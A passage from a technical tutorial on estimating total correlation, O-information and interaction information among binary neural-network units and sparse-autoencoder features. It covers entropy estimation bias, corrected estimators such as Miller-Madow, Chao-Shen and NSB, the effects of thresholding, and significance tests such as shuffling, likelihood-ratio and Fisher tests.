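|---|---|---|
| X | a and c | a and c |
| Y | b and a | b and c |
| Z | c and b | exclusive-or of a and b, and c |

In both distributions, each variable has an entropy of 2 bits, while each pair and the whole triple have 3 bits. O-information, r̄ and v̄ are therefore the same for both.

Less common versions of entropy also fail to distinguish the two distributions, because both consist of eight equally likely patterns. James and Crutchfield also ran several standard algorithms that infer networks of dependence from data. For both distributions, the algorithms returned three unconnected variables.

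The methods that distinguish the two distributions depend on which values occur together. One is the Gács-Körner common information, the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed from each of X, Y and Z alone. It is 0 bits in the dyadic distribution and 1 bit in the triadic one, where the shared variable is coin c. Decomposition can also distinguish them if we treat X and Y as units and Z as the label. BROJA assigns the dyadic distribution one unique bit from each unit, and the triadic distribution one redundant and one synergistic bit. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns one redundant and one synergistic bit to both, so it does not distinguish them.

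James and Crutchfield imagine three probes in brain tissue, each recording which of two neurons are active. The readings could come from three pairs of synchronised neurons, or from a synchronised triple and an exclusive-or triple, and the entropies would be the same in both cases. Recording the six neurons separately would remove the ambiguity by showing which ones are synchronised. A researcher who merges several features into one cluster, or sorts activation strengths into four levels, runs the same risk, because the entropies of the merged variables can hide structure that the separate binary units would reveal.

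### Synergy in large groups

How often such structure occurs depends partly on the size of the group. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) calculated the average O-information of n binary units whose joint distribution is drawn at random. If all distributions are equally likely, the average for large n is close to 1.22 − 0.28n bits, which is about −1.6 bits for 10 units and −4.4 bits for 20. In simulations, the values vary little around the average, so nearly all large random systems are synergy-dominated. For continuous variables with random Gaussian distributions, synergy grows even faster with n. With eight such variables, fewer than one system in a thousand was redundancy-dominated.

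The binary result comes from averaging. A random draw gives each of the 2ⁿ patterns its own probability. The probability that two particular units both fire is a sum over a quarter of all patterns, and the random differences almost cancel in that sum. Any two units in a group of 20 are therefore nearly independent. But once we know the states of 19 units, only two patterns remain, and one is often much more likely than the other. Each unit shares about 0.28 bits with all the others together and almost nothing with any one of them.

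By contrast, O-information is never negative in tree-structured models, in which each variable depends directly on at most one other, as Liardi and colleagues prove. If a label influences each unit separately, the O-information of units and label equals the total correlation of the units, which is 0.32 bits for the two noisy dog units. If each unit in a chain depends only on the one before, the O-information is the sum of the mutual informations between units two steps apart. O-information can't be positive when independent units jointly determine a label, as in the AND gate. The theorem applies only when every variable in the tree is measured, because a hidden variable with four values, one for each pattern, can generate an exclusive-or triple, whose O-information is negative.

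Researchers often choose trees because an algorithm can find the best one quickly, while finding the best general network is computationally very hard. A fitted tree will look redundancy-dominated regardless of the data, so its O-information is not evidence about them.

Models with only pairwise interactions can contain some synergy, but less than the distributions they are fitted to. Liardi and colleagues drew random distributions of three, six and nine variables and fitted the pairwise model with the highest entropy to each. The fitted models matched the averages and covariances to within about 1%, yet their O-information was consistently higher than that of the original distributions. Higher O-information can reflect more redundancy or less synergy, so Liardi and colleagues also computed the sum of total correlation and dual total correlation, which measures the overall strength of dependence.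 This sum was lower in the fitted models, which points to lost synergy, and the loss grew with the number of variables. Factor analysis, which explains many variables by a few underlying ones, also lost synergy, and it lost more when fewer factors were used.

An earlier simulation by Rosas and colleagues is consistent with this. In systems of five binary units with random interactions, O-information was close to zero when only pairs interacted and became negative when larger groups interacted.

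None of this shows that the units of a trained network are mostly synergistic. Liardi and colleagues worked only with random and synthetic data, and they say it is unknown whether large real systems lean towards synergy as strongly as random ones do. Evolution may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against errors and noise. Sparse features also differ from the random binary systems, since a sparse feature may fire on one in 200 inputs, while every unit in a large random system fires on about half.

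## Estimating the measures from counts

The examples so far have used exact probabilities. For a trained network, a researcher must estimate the probabilities from a sample of N inputs. Averaging over repeated samples reduces the random error in the resulting estimates but not their systematic error, called bias. Estimates of all three measures are biased, and the bias can be larger than the true value.

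### The procedure

1. Choose a firing threshold and turn each unit's responses into ones and zeros.
2. Count how often each on-off pattern occurs. For conditional total correlation, count separately within each label value.
3. Compute the entropies of the single units and of the whole pattern, treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. These are plug-in estimates.
4. Add and subtract the entropies as the definitions require.

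Step 3 can use the raw counts. If pattern i occurs cᵢ times, then

H = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ cᵢ log₂ cᵢ

Suppose two units respond to 200 photographs, half of which show a dog.

| A | B | Dog | No dog | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Unit A fires on 95 of the 200 photographs and B on 90. Each column of counts gives three entropies and a total correlation.

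| Photographs | H(A) | H(B) | H(A,B) | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.998 | 0.993 | 1.841 | 0.150 |
| Dog | 0.722 | 0.881 | 1.571 | 0.032 |
| No dog | 0.610 | 0.722 | 1.319 | 0.013 |

The total correlation is 0.150 bits. The conditional total correlation is the average of the last two rows, weighted by the number of photographs: ½ · 0.032 + ½ · 0.013 = 0.023 bits. The interaction information of A, B and the label is the first minus the second, 0.127 bits, so the label accounts for about 85% of the dependence between the units.

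### Why plug-in entropy is too low

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If we throw it three times, all three throws match with probability 1/4, and the plug-in entropy is 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and it is 0.918 bits. The average estimate is 0.689 bits, and every possible estimate is below the true value. Grassberger (2021), in *On Generalized Schürmann Entropy Estimators*, obtained the same average by drawing 100 million such triples.

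The observed frequencies are correct on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, so random deviations lower it more often than they raise it. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, prove that the average plug-in entropy can never exceed the true one, and derive the size of the shortfall. Let p̂ be the observed frequency of a pattern and p its true probability. The plug-in entropy is

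−Σ p̂ log₂ p̂ = −Σ p̂ log₂ p − Σ p̂ log₂(p̂/p)

The first term on the right averages to the true entropy, because p̂ averages to p. The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observed frequencies from the true probabilities, which is never negative. Its average is therefore the shortfall. For small deviations, the divergence is approximately

Σ (p̂ − p)² / (2p ln 2)

With N independent inputs, the average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so each pattern contributes (1 − p)/(2N ln 2). If K patterns can occur, their probabilities add up to 1, and the total is

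shortfall ≈ (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

This is the Miller-Madow term, named after work by William Madow in 1948 and George Miller in 1955. Papers that measure entropy in nats omit the ln 2. For 100 throws of a fair coin, the term is 0.007 bits. For three throws it is 0.24 bits, but the true shortfall is 0.31 bits, because the approximation is accurate only when each pattern occurs many times.

The derivation also assumes that the inputs are independent. Neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other, so a million tokens from a few long documents can give a larger bias than the formula predicts for a million inputs.

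### The bias of the three measures

Each of the n single entropies in total correlation is too low by 1/(2N ln 2), since a binary unit has two states. If all 2ⁿ patterns can occur, the joint entropy is too low by (2ⁿ − 1)/(2N ln 2). Because we subtract the joint entropy, its larger shortfall raises the result:

bias of total correlation ≈ (2ⁿ − 1 − n) / (2N ln 2)

For two units, the numerator is 1. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the more general numerator (r − 1)(s − 1) for the mutual information of two variables with r and s values. This is also the number of degrees of freedom in the standard chi-square test of independence.

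For ten units and 10,000 inputs, the numerator is 1,013 and the bias is 0.073 bits. Ten independent units would thus appear to share nearly as much information as two perfect duplicates that fire on 1% of inputs, whose total correlation is 0.081 bits. Reducing the bias to 0.01 bits would take about 73,000 inputs.

Conditional total correlation has a larger bias because each label value has only part of the data. For a label value with N_y inputs, the bias is (2ⁿ − 1 − n)/(2N_y ln 2). The average gives it the weight N_y/N, which cancels N_y, so every label value adds the same amount, however rare it is. With m label values,

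bias of conditional total correlation ≈ m (2ⁿ − 1 − n) / (2N ln 2)

Subtracting this from the bias of total correlation gives the bias of the redundancy-synergy index:

bias of the difference ≈ −(m − 1)(2ⁿ − 1 − n) / (2N ln 2)

The bias is negative, towards synergy, and grows with the number of label values, so the same units can look more synergistic about a label with 100 classes than about one with two. For two units, the difference is their interaction information, and with a binary label its bias is only −1/(2N ln 2).

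In the dog example, the expected biases are +0.004 bits for total correlation, +0.007 for conditional total correlation and −0.004 for interaction information. Subtracting them gives 0.146, 0.015 and 0.131 bits. This barely changes total correlation and interaction information, but it lowers conditional total correlation by a third.

Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, recommend testing bias corrections on information measures as well as on entropies, because an error that is small relative to an entropy can be large relative to an information measure. In the ten-unit example, the joint entropy is about 10 bits and is underestimated by less than 1%. The true total correlation is zero, so the same error accounts for the whole estimate. Ince and colleagues also warn against comparing descriptions with different numbers of possible patterns, because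 the more detailed one has more bias and can appear more informative for that reason alone.

### When fewer patterns can occur

Three identical units produce only two patterns, so the estimates of their single and joint entropies are all too low by the same amount, 1/(2N ln 2). The estimated total correlation is three single entropies minus one joint entropy, so it is too low by 2/(2N ln 2). The correction formula for eight possible patterns subtracts another 4/(2N ln 2), as if the estimate were too high, which triples the error. With 100 inputs, the average estimate is 1.986 bits before this correction and 1.957 after it, while the true value is 2.

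The general formula uses K, the number of patterns that can actually occur:

bias of total correlation ≈ (K − 1 − n) / (2N ln 2)

It gives a numerator of −2 for three identical units and the correct result for independent ones. For the exclusive-or triple, K is 4 and the numerator is 0, because the shortfalls of the single and joint entropies cancel. The next table lists the numerators for all three measures. Dividing the numerators by 2N ln 2 converts them to bits.

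| Three fair units | Total correlation of all three | Total correlation of two, given the third | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +4 | +2 | −1 |
| Identical | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | −2 | +3 |

The estimate of interaction information is biased towards synergy for independent units and for identical units, and towards redundancy for the exclusive-or. With 1,000 inputs, even the largest bias in the table is only 0.003 bits, so triples of frequently firing binary units need no correction at that sample size.

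In practice K is unknown, so people usually substitute the number of patterns in the sample, which misses rare patterns and makes the correction too small. Ince and colleagues describe a Bayesian procedure that estimates how many patterns are missing. K is also awkward to define for two identical units that occasionally disagree because of noise. Four patterns can occur, but two may be so rare that N inputs never include them. The formula then overstates the bias with K = 4 and may understate it with K = 2.

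### Simulations with known answers

Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, measured the bias on artificial triples with a known O-information, which for triples is the interaction information. Each variable had between 2 and 50 equally likely levels, and the sample size ranged from 500 to 20,000. Gehlen and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination and built three kinds of triple:

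- independent variables, with a true value of 0;
- three copies of one variable, with the maximum value, log₂ K for K levels;
- an extended exclusive-or, in which two variables are independent and the third is their sum modulo K, with the minimum value, −log₂ K.

The bias was most serious for the independent triples, and it was towards synergy. It was worst when the sample size was between K² and K³, enough to cover the possible pairs of levels but not the possible triples. With 50 levels and 10,000 samples, the average estimate was −3.11 bits, which is more than half of the way from zero to the minimum for 50 levels, −5.64 bits.

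The estimates for the three copies were biased towards synergy only when there were fewer samples than levels, so Gehlen and colleagues used sample sizes of at most 50 to observe the bias. The estimates for the extended exclusive-or were biased towards redundancy when the sample was too small to cover the K² patterns that occur. The directions of both biases match the signs in the table above.

Gehlen and colleagues then applied the Miller-Madow correction, using the number of patterns that occurred in the sample. For independent triples, it removed part of the bias when the sample size was between K² and K³, but often made the estimate worse with smaller samples. For the copies, it overcorrected when the number of samples was close to the number of levels. One reason is that they had set the boundaries between levels to put equally many samples in each, which removes the bias of the single-variable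 entropies, but the formula still corrects for that bias. For the extended exclusive-or, the correction helped wherever the bias was noticeable.

The case with 50 levels also shows why the formula can't use all possible patterns when the sample is small. Doing so would give a bias of −(K − 1)³/(2N ln 2), or −8.5 bits, which is below the lowest value that O-information can have.

The standard deviation across the 30 trials was at most 0.08 bits, even where the bias was several bits. A researcher who judged the estimates by how closely repeated samples agree would have trusted even the badly biased ones.

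Gehlen and colleagues also analyzed data from 1,684 participants in a Finnish health study, with ten levels per variable. Most triples had negative O-information. But simulated independent triples of the same size averaged −0.377 bits, almost exactly at the peak of the real distribution, so most of the apparent synergy was probably bias. The correction moved the simulated average only to −0.142. The most strongly synergistic triples were more reliable. After Gehlen and colleagues removed variables that were ratios, sums or means of others, the top five triples were the same with and without the correction, as were 36 of the top 50.

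Binary units have only two levels (K = 2), so a single triple of them is far easier to estimate than a triple of variables with many levels. For 500 inputs, the formula gives a bias of −0.0014 bits for independent triples. Larger groups of binary units are hard to estimate again, because 17 of them can form about as many patterns as three variables with 50 levels each.

### Corrected estimators

Several methods correct entropy more carefully than Miller-Madow. The jackknife assumes that the shortfall is proportional to 1/N but doesn't need to know K. It recomputes the plug-in entropy N times, leaving out one input each time, and combines the results:

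H_jackknife = N · H − (N − 1) · (average of the leave-one-out entropies)

If the shortfall is c/N with all inputs and c/(N − 1) with one left out, the two terms contain −c and +c, which cancel. Leaving out any input with the same pattern gives the same entropy, so the calculation needs only one leave-one-out entropy for each distinct pattern.

Grassberger's estimator replaces the logarithm of each count with a function G that allows for sampling error in small counts. In nats, it is

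H_Grassberger = ψ(N) − (1/N) Σ cᵢ G(cᵢ)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large N. The first values of G are −1.27 for a count of 1, 0.73 for counts of 2 and 3, and 1.40 for counts of 4 and 5.

The Chao-Shen estimator corrects for patterns missing from the sample. It estimates the total probability of the observed patterns as 1 − f₁/N, where f₁ is the number of patterns that occur exactly once, and multiplies every observed frequency by this factor. It then divides each pattern's contribution to the entropy by the probability that a sample of N inputs would include that pattern. This gives rare patterns more weight, to compensate for similarly rare patterns that the sample missed.

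Bayesian estimators begin with an assumption about which distributions are plausible. The simplest adds an imaginary count to every possible pattern before averaging over the distributions that could have produced the data. Arora and colleagues explain that when there are many possible patterns, the size of this count almost completely determines the estimate. The NSB estimator, named after Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, averages over many sizes, weighted so that all values of the entropy are roughly equally likely before any data are seen.

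The table gives each estimator's result, in bits, for the two ways three throws of the coin can split, 3–0 and 2–1. The Miller-Madow correction counts only the sides that came up, and the Bayesian estimate adds one imaginary throw for each side.

| Estimator | All three match | Two and one | Average (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Miller-Madow | 0 | 1.16 | 0.87 |
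| Jackknife | 0 | 1.42 | 1.07 |
| Grassberger | 0.28 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Chao-Shen | 0 | 1.54 | 1.15 |
| Bayesian | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Grassberger's estimator is unbiased for a fair coin, whatever the number of throws, but not for uneven probabilities. Its individual results are still poor, since neither outcome gives a value close to 1. The Bayesian results vary least but are too low on average. Reducing bias can therefore make results more variable, so comparisons usually use the mean squared error, which includes both.

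### How the estimators compare

La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *To BEE or Not to BEE*, compared 18 estimators from one software package on entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information. They generated random distributions with 256 to 262,144 possible patterns, at low, medium and high values of the quantity to be estimated, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The samples contained 8 to 16,384 inputs. The table shows the mean squared error for mutual information with 256 patterns, in squared nats.

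| Estimator | 64 inputs | 256 inputs | 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.674 | 0.124 | 0.011 |
| NSB | 0.730 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| Miller-Madow | 0.501 | 0.044 | 0.002 |
| Grassberger (1988 version) | 0.248 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Chao-Shen | 0.086 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Chao-Wang-Jost | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The Chao-Shen estimator and the later Chao-Wang-Jost estimator, which also corrects for unseen patterns, performed best overall. They needed the fewest samples for their estimates to settle, and their advantage grew with the number of patterns. The 1988 version of Grassberger's estimator and a variant by Schürmann came next, followed by Miller-Madow, a 2003 version of Grassberger's estimator and an estimator by Zhang. The plug-in estimate and most Bayesian estimators needed more data, and three of the 18 estimators were unstable.

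La Torre and colleagues used a generous standard for "settled", requiring only that further data change the mean squared error by less than 0.1. Chao-Shen meets it at 64 inputs in the table, where its typical error is still 0.29 nats (0.42 bits), much larger than the total correlation of most sparse features. The smallest case has as many patterns as eight binary units. At that size the leading estimators had no clear advantage for entropy itself, and Miller-Madow and some simple Bayesian estimators were more accurate when averaged over all sample sizes.

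The comparison doesn't include the jackknife, but Arora and colleagues tested it on random distributions with 2 to 1,000 categories and samples of 10 to 10,000. They made 40 comparisons, each judged by either average bias or mean squared error. The jackknife was best in nine and the plug-in estimate in one. The simple Bayesian estimator was best most often, but they had drawn the distributions from the same family that such estimators assume. With at least ten samples per category, the differences between estimators were mostly small.

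The choice of estimator can also change conclusions from real data. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of how strongly a noun's grammatical gender predicts the adjectives used with it. Replacing the plug-in estimate with NSB cut the measured association by nearly half in several languages. In Spanish, it fell from 20.5% to 10.5% of the possible maximum.

Bayesian estimators are less dependable with very small samples. *SENECA* (2026) found that NSB did well on some well-sampled distributions but was unreliable on samples of ten items, and gave no result in the roughly 6% of trials where every item was different. In a test discussed by Grassberger, a binary variable depended on a variable with about 4,000 values, but with no regular pattern. For small samples, where most values appeared at most once, Grassberger's estimate of the mutual information fell towards zero, while a Bayesian estimate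 stayed near the correct value. Grassberger argues that such a sample contains no evidence of the dependence, so the Bayesian estimate must have come from its prior assumptions.

No correction can recover information that the sample lacks. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested this on the mutual information between the on-off patterns of units in small trained networks and the class of the input. The study grouped 138 cases by occupancy, the number of distinct patterns in the sample divided by the number of inputs.

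When occupancy was below 0.05, the plug-in estimate averaged 1.44 bits and Miller-Madow lowered it by 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. When occupancy was above 0.3, Miller-Madow subtracted so much that its estimate averaged −1.15 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Grassberger, Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost gave plausible values, but above 0.9 these stayed within 0.07 bits of the entropy of the class, the highest possible value. When almost every input has its own pattern, the pattern appears to determine the class, whatever the network has learned. These three estimators' corrections to the entropy of the patterns and to the joint entropy of patterns and classes are then nearly equal and cancel, so the estimates stay near the maximum and can be mistaken for strong results.

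Occupancy and the share of patterns that occur only once are easy to report with any estimate. If both are low, the choice of estimator matters little. If both are high, using fewer units or more inputs will help more than a better estimator.

### Correcting the whole measure

One can correct the final measure instead of each entropy. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, did this for redundancy and synergy separately. The bias of synergy was much larger because synergy depends on the joint table of both units and the label. Redundancy depends only on the two smaller tables that pair one unit with the label. If each unit has R levels, the bias of synergy grows with R² and that of redundancy at most with R. Without correction, small samples could make a system look mostly synergistic when redundancy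 was larger.

One correction, quadratic extrapolation, recomputes the measure on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve of the form a/N + b/N² to the bias, and extrapolates to an infinite sample. Another shuffles the labels among the inputs, which destroys all information about the labels, and subtracts the value that remains. Extrapolation tended to leave synergy slightly too high and shuffling slightly too low, so Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two.

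These corrections worked well when N was above 4 · S · R², where S is the number of label values. For two binary units and a binary label, this threshold is 32 inputs. Replacing each unit with a group of five binary units raises R to 32 and the threshold to 8,192 inputs.

Ince and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to detect a dependence can keep the plug-in estimate, because corrections add random variation and make weak effects harder to find. Bâ proves that subtracting a fixed Miller-Madow term leaves the variance unchanged, but this applies only if the number of possible patterns is known. Estimating that number from the sample adds variation again.

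### What the threshold does

Making units binary reduces the number of patterns and therefore the bias, but it discards information about the exact strengths of their activations. In simulations by Lorenz and colleagues with 512 samples, uncorrected estimates were accurate only for variables with two levels, while corrected estimates remained accurate for up to six.

Reducing each unit to on or off can't increase total correlation. The same holds within each label value, so conditional total correlation can't increase either, as long as the label stays the same. Interaction information is the difference between the two, so it can rise or fall, depending on which falls more.

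Suppose units A and B fire together on half of all inputs and are both silent on the rest. When they fire, each has a strength of 1 or 2, chosen independently with equal probability. The label is 1 if both fire with the same strength, and 0 otherwise.

| What we record for A and B | Total correlation | Conditional total correlation | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strength (0, 1 or 2) | 1 | 1.19 | −0.19 |
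| Whether the strength is above 0 | 1 | 0.69 | +0.31 |
| Whether the strength is above 1 | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.21 |

With exact strengths, the units are synergistic about the label, because comparing them shows whether they are equal. A threshold of 0 makes the units identical, so they give the same information about the label, which can be 1 only if they fire, and the net synergy becomes net redundancy. With a threshold of 1, the sign is negative again, indicating net synergy, but the total correlation falls from 1 bit to 0.07. More data would not remove these differences, because the values have no sampling error.

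Thresholding the label can also increase conditional total correlation. Suppose the label is the strength of a third unit, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and A and B fire exactly when it is 2. Given the exact strength, A and B are constant, so their conditional total correlation is 0. If we record only whether the third unit fires, A and B still vary together on the two thirds of inputs where it does, and the conditional total correlation is 0.67 bits.

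A ReLU unit has a natural threshold at zero, above which it passes a signal on. In the first layer of a ReLU network, the information that activation strengths carry about a label equals the information in the on-off pattern plus the information the strengths add once the pattern is known. This is a special case of a decomposition in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*. Reducing the strengths to on-off values discards only the second part, which may be large.

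Other common choices don't suit sparse units. Gehlen and colleagues put equal numbers of samples in each level, so with two levels the threshold is the median. A feature that fires on one token in 200 has a median strength of zero, and no threshold can divide its tokens into equal halves. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a method for explaining model predictions, recommends reporting how continuous variables are discretized and evaluating that choice separately. For binary units, this means repeating the calculation at several thresholds and checking whether the sign of the interaction information stays the same.

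## Rare units, large groups and tests of significance

Two independent units that each fire on 0.1% of tokens fire together on one token in a million, so a sample of a million tokens contains one joint firing on average. By the Poisson distribution, 37% of such samples contain none and 26% contain two or more. Finding zero or two joint firings is therefore not enough to show that the units are dependent.

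The table shows how many tokens it takes before independent units should fire together five times.

| Firing rate of each unit | Two units | Three units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 5 million |
| 0.5% | 200,000 | 40 million |
| 0.1% | 5 million | 5 billion |

Avoidance is especially hard to detect. The earlier pair of units that each fire on 1% of inputs and never together has a total correlation of about 0.00015 bits, and the plug-in bias for independent units is the same size at about 5,000 inputs. In a sample of that size, independent units would fire together 0.5 times on average, and in 61% of samples they would never do so. No estimator can distinguish them from units that never fire together in those samples, because the counts are identical. At 30,000 inputs, independent units produce no joint firings in only 5% of samples.

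An excess of joint firings is easier to detect than a shortage. Suppose two units each fire on 0.1% of tokens and fire together ten times in a million tokens. Their total correlation is only 0.00002 bits, but if the tokens are independent, independent units would fire together that often in about one sample in ten million.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared sparse-autoencoder features in neighbouring layers of the language model GPT-2 small. They warn that correlations may be spurious if a pair of features fires together fewer than about ten times. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million.

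Ten joint firings is a reasonable minimum for precision, since a count of ten has a random error of about three. This minimum can't replace a significance test, because the number of joint firings expected under independence depends on how often each feature fires. If two features each fire on 0.1% of 10 million tokens, ten joint firings are expected under independence. If each fires on only 100 of those tokens, the expected number is 0.001, and even two joint firings would be strong evidence of a link.

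Evidence about triples can depend on the same few tokens. Suppose A and B fire independently, each on one token in 200. A third unit could fire when exactly one of them does, or when at least one does. These two possibilities differ only on tokens where both A and B fire, about 25 in a million.

### Shuffling

Shuffling the data shows what an estimate looks like when the units are independent. For total correlation, permuting the entries of each column separately keeps every unit's number of firings but moves them to random rows. The test recomputes the total correlation on each of P tables shuffled this way. If s of them have a total correlation at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (s + 1)/(P + 1), the formula in *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* (2023). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

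The average over the shuffles also estimates the plug-in bias under independence, without assuming which patterns can occur. For ten independent units that each fire on 1% of 10,000 inputs, the bias formula predicts 0.073 bits if it counts all 1,024 patterns. Adding up the expected error of each pattern gives only about 0.0045 bits, because three or more of the units hardly ever fire together. Shuffling also gives about 0.0045 bits.

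A small p-value means only that some of the units depend on each other. Two identical units among eight unrelated ones are enough to produce one. To find out whether a whole group is connected, one can divide it into two parts in every possible way, shuffle the rows of one part against the other, and require a small p-value for every division. *Interaction Measures, Partition Lattices and Kernel Tests for High-Order Interactions* uses this scheme with other measures of dependence. Three identical units and an exclusive-or triple both pass this test, so it doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

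A permutation test for conditional total correlation shuffles each unit's column separately within each label value, so each unit keeps its firing rate in every class. Shuffling across all rows would also destroy the units' relation to the label and give the shuffled classes the wrong firing rates. *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (2016) extends the test to any proposed grouping of units. It shuffles the columns in each group together to check whether the groups are independent of each other within each class.

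### The likelihood-ratio test

A formula can replace the shuffles when counts are large. The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the data are under two models. One gives every pattern its own probability, and the other gives every unit its own firing rate and assumes independence. Twice the natural logarithm of the ratio is

G² = 2N ln 2 · TC

where TC is the plug-in estimate in bits. Garner and McGill (1956), in *The Relation Between Information and Variance Analyses*, write the constant 2 ln 2 as 1.3863.

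If the units are independent, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of free probabilities in the full joint distribution minus the number in the independent model, which is 2ⁿ − 1 − n for n binary units. The test for conditional total correlation with m label values has m times as many. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit, gives the matching rule for two variables with more than two values. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so the same numbers appear in the bias formulas.

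In the earlier example of 200 photographs, units A and B have a total correlation of 0.1497 bits, so G² is 41.5. With one degree of freedom, the p-value is about one in ten billion. The conditional total correlation given the dog label is 0.0225 bits, so G² is 6.24. With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.044, which is weak evidence that anything besides dogs links the units.

The approximation fails for rare units, and can make the test either too lenient or too strict. Suppose two units each fire on 1% of 19,200 inputs and never together. G² is then just above 3.84, the 5% significance threshold. But independent units with these rates would fire together only 1.9 times on average, and about 15% of samples would contain no joint firing, so the test gives too many false positives for avoidance. For the ten rare units above, the test is far too strict. The chi-square distribution has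 1,013 degrees of freedom, while G² for independent units averages only about 62. Total correlation would have to reach 0.078 bits to be significant, almost the value for a pair of perfect duplicates.

For two rare units, Fisher's exact test avoids both problems. If the units fire a and b times in N rows, the probability of k joint firings under independence is

C(a, k) · C(N − a, b − k) / C(N, b)

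where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. Adding the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the observed one gives the p-value that an unlimited number of shuffles would give. Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, compares this test with the likelihood ratio for associations between words in two languages, where most pairs are rare.

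### A null model for interaction information

Interaction information needs a different null model, meaning artificial data that keep some properties of the real data and remove the one being tested. *Algorithms for Efficient Mining of Statistically Significant Attribute Association Information* (2012) shuffles only one variable. This also breaks that variable's pairwise relations, so a significant result may reflect only those relations. In the AND gate, for example, shuffling C brings the interaction information from −0.19 bits to nearly zero. The test would therefore report a significant interaction, although the gate has no three-way component.

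The right null model for testing structure beyond pairs is the pairwise model from the section on interaction information, which keeps all three pairwise tables. In this model, the odds ratio of A and B is the same whether or not C fires. The odds ratio is the number of rows where A and B both fire times the number where neither fires, divided by the number where A fires without B times the number where B fires without A. *The quantification of Simpsons paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2021) traces this test to Bartlett in 1935. The test statistic is G² = 2N ln 2 times the three-way component, with one degree of freedom for binary units.

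The odds ratio of A and B is 60 × 10 / (20 × 10) = 3 among the dog photographs and 5 × 70 / (10 × 15) = 2.3 among the others. The three-way component is only 0.0004 bits, with a G² of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.75. Pairwise links therefore account for the interaction information of 0.127 bits, although a test that shuffles one column would make it look highly significant.

When counts are too small for the chi-square approximation, one can use an exact test. Hernández and colleagues point out that three binary variables with fixed pairwise tables have only one free number. Increasing it adds the same amount to four of the eight patterns and subtracts it from the other four. Only 16 tables of whole counts have the same pairwise counts as the photographs, so one can list them all and compute their probabilities.

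The three-way test can also make the conditional test more powerful. *A Constructive Procedure for Modeling Categorical Variables* (2018) splits the conditional G² into a part for how the link between units differs across label values and a part for the link common to all of them. For the photographs, the 6.24 splits into 0.10 and 6.14. Since the first part is negligible, one can test the second alone with one degree of freedom, which lowers the p-value from 0.044 to 0.013.

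None of these tests shows whether the sign of an interaction information is reliable. To assess that, one can resample the data with replacement many times, recompute the bias-corrected value each time, and check how often the sign changes.

### Testing millions of pairs

Levinson's 20,480 features form about 209 million pairs. If all the pairs were independent, about 209,000 would still pass a test at the 0.1% significance level by chance. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, each pair would need a p-value below 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shuffling would need more than four billion repetitions per pair to reach that, so an exact formula is the only practical choice.

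A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. One shuffle of the whole table supplies 209 million independent pairs. Dividing the number of shuffled pairs above a threshold by the number of real pairs above it estimates the rate. The comparison should group pairs by firing rate, because otherwise frequent units can dominate it. *A Permutation Approach to Testing Interactions in Many Dimensions* (Simon and Tibshirani, 2012) uses permutations to find pairs whose correlation differs between two classes. In the paper's simulations, this method found more interactions at a lower false discovery rate than the standard approach of fitting a separate regression to each pair.

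The problem is worse for triples. Hernández and colleagues divided Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* into 512 parts and tested every triplet of 400 words. They used a significance level of 0.1% and gave the threshold as 0.01 bits, but that figure is in nats and should be 0.015 bits. There are 10.6 million triplets, so about 10,600 would pass by chance. The strongest, "america", "south" and "north", has a three-way component of 0.065 bits. By the chi-square approximation, chance would produce a triplet that strong about once in 8,000 such searches. The second-strongest, "inherit", "occasional" and "appearance", has 0.040 bits, and chance should produce about one triplet that strong in a single search.

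### Tokens from the same document

All these tests treat the rows as independent, but neighbouring tokens share a topic. Suppose a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and two unrelated features are each active in 1% of documents and fire on a tenth of the tokens in those documents. Each feature fires on 0.1% of all tokens, and the expected number of joint firings is still one. But about 10% of samples contain a document in which both features are active, and such a document has about ten joint firings on average. The chance of finding at least ten is therefore about 5%, compared with one in ten million if the rows were independent.

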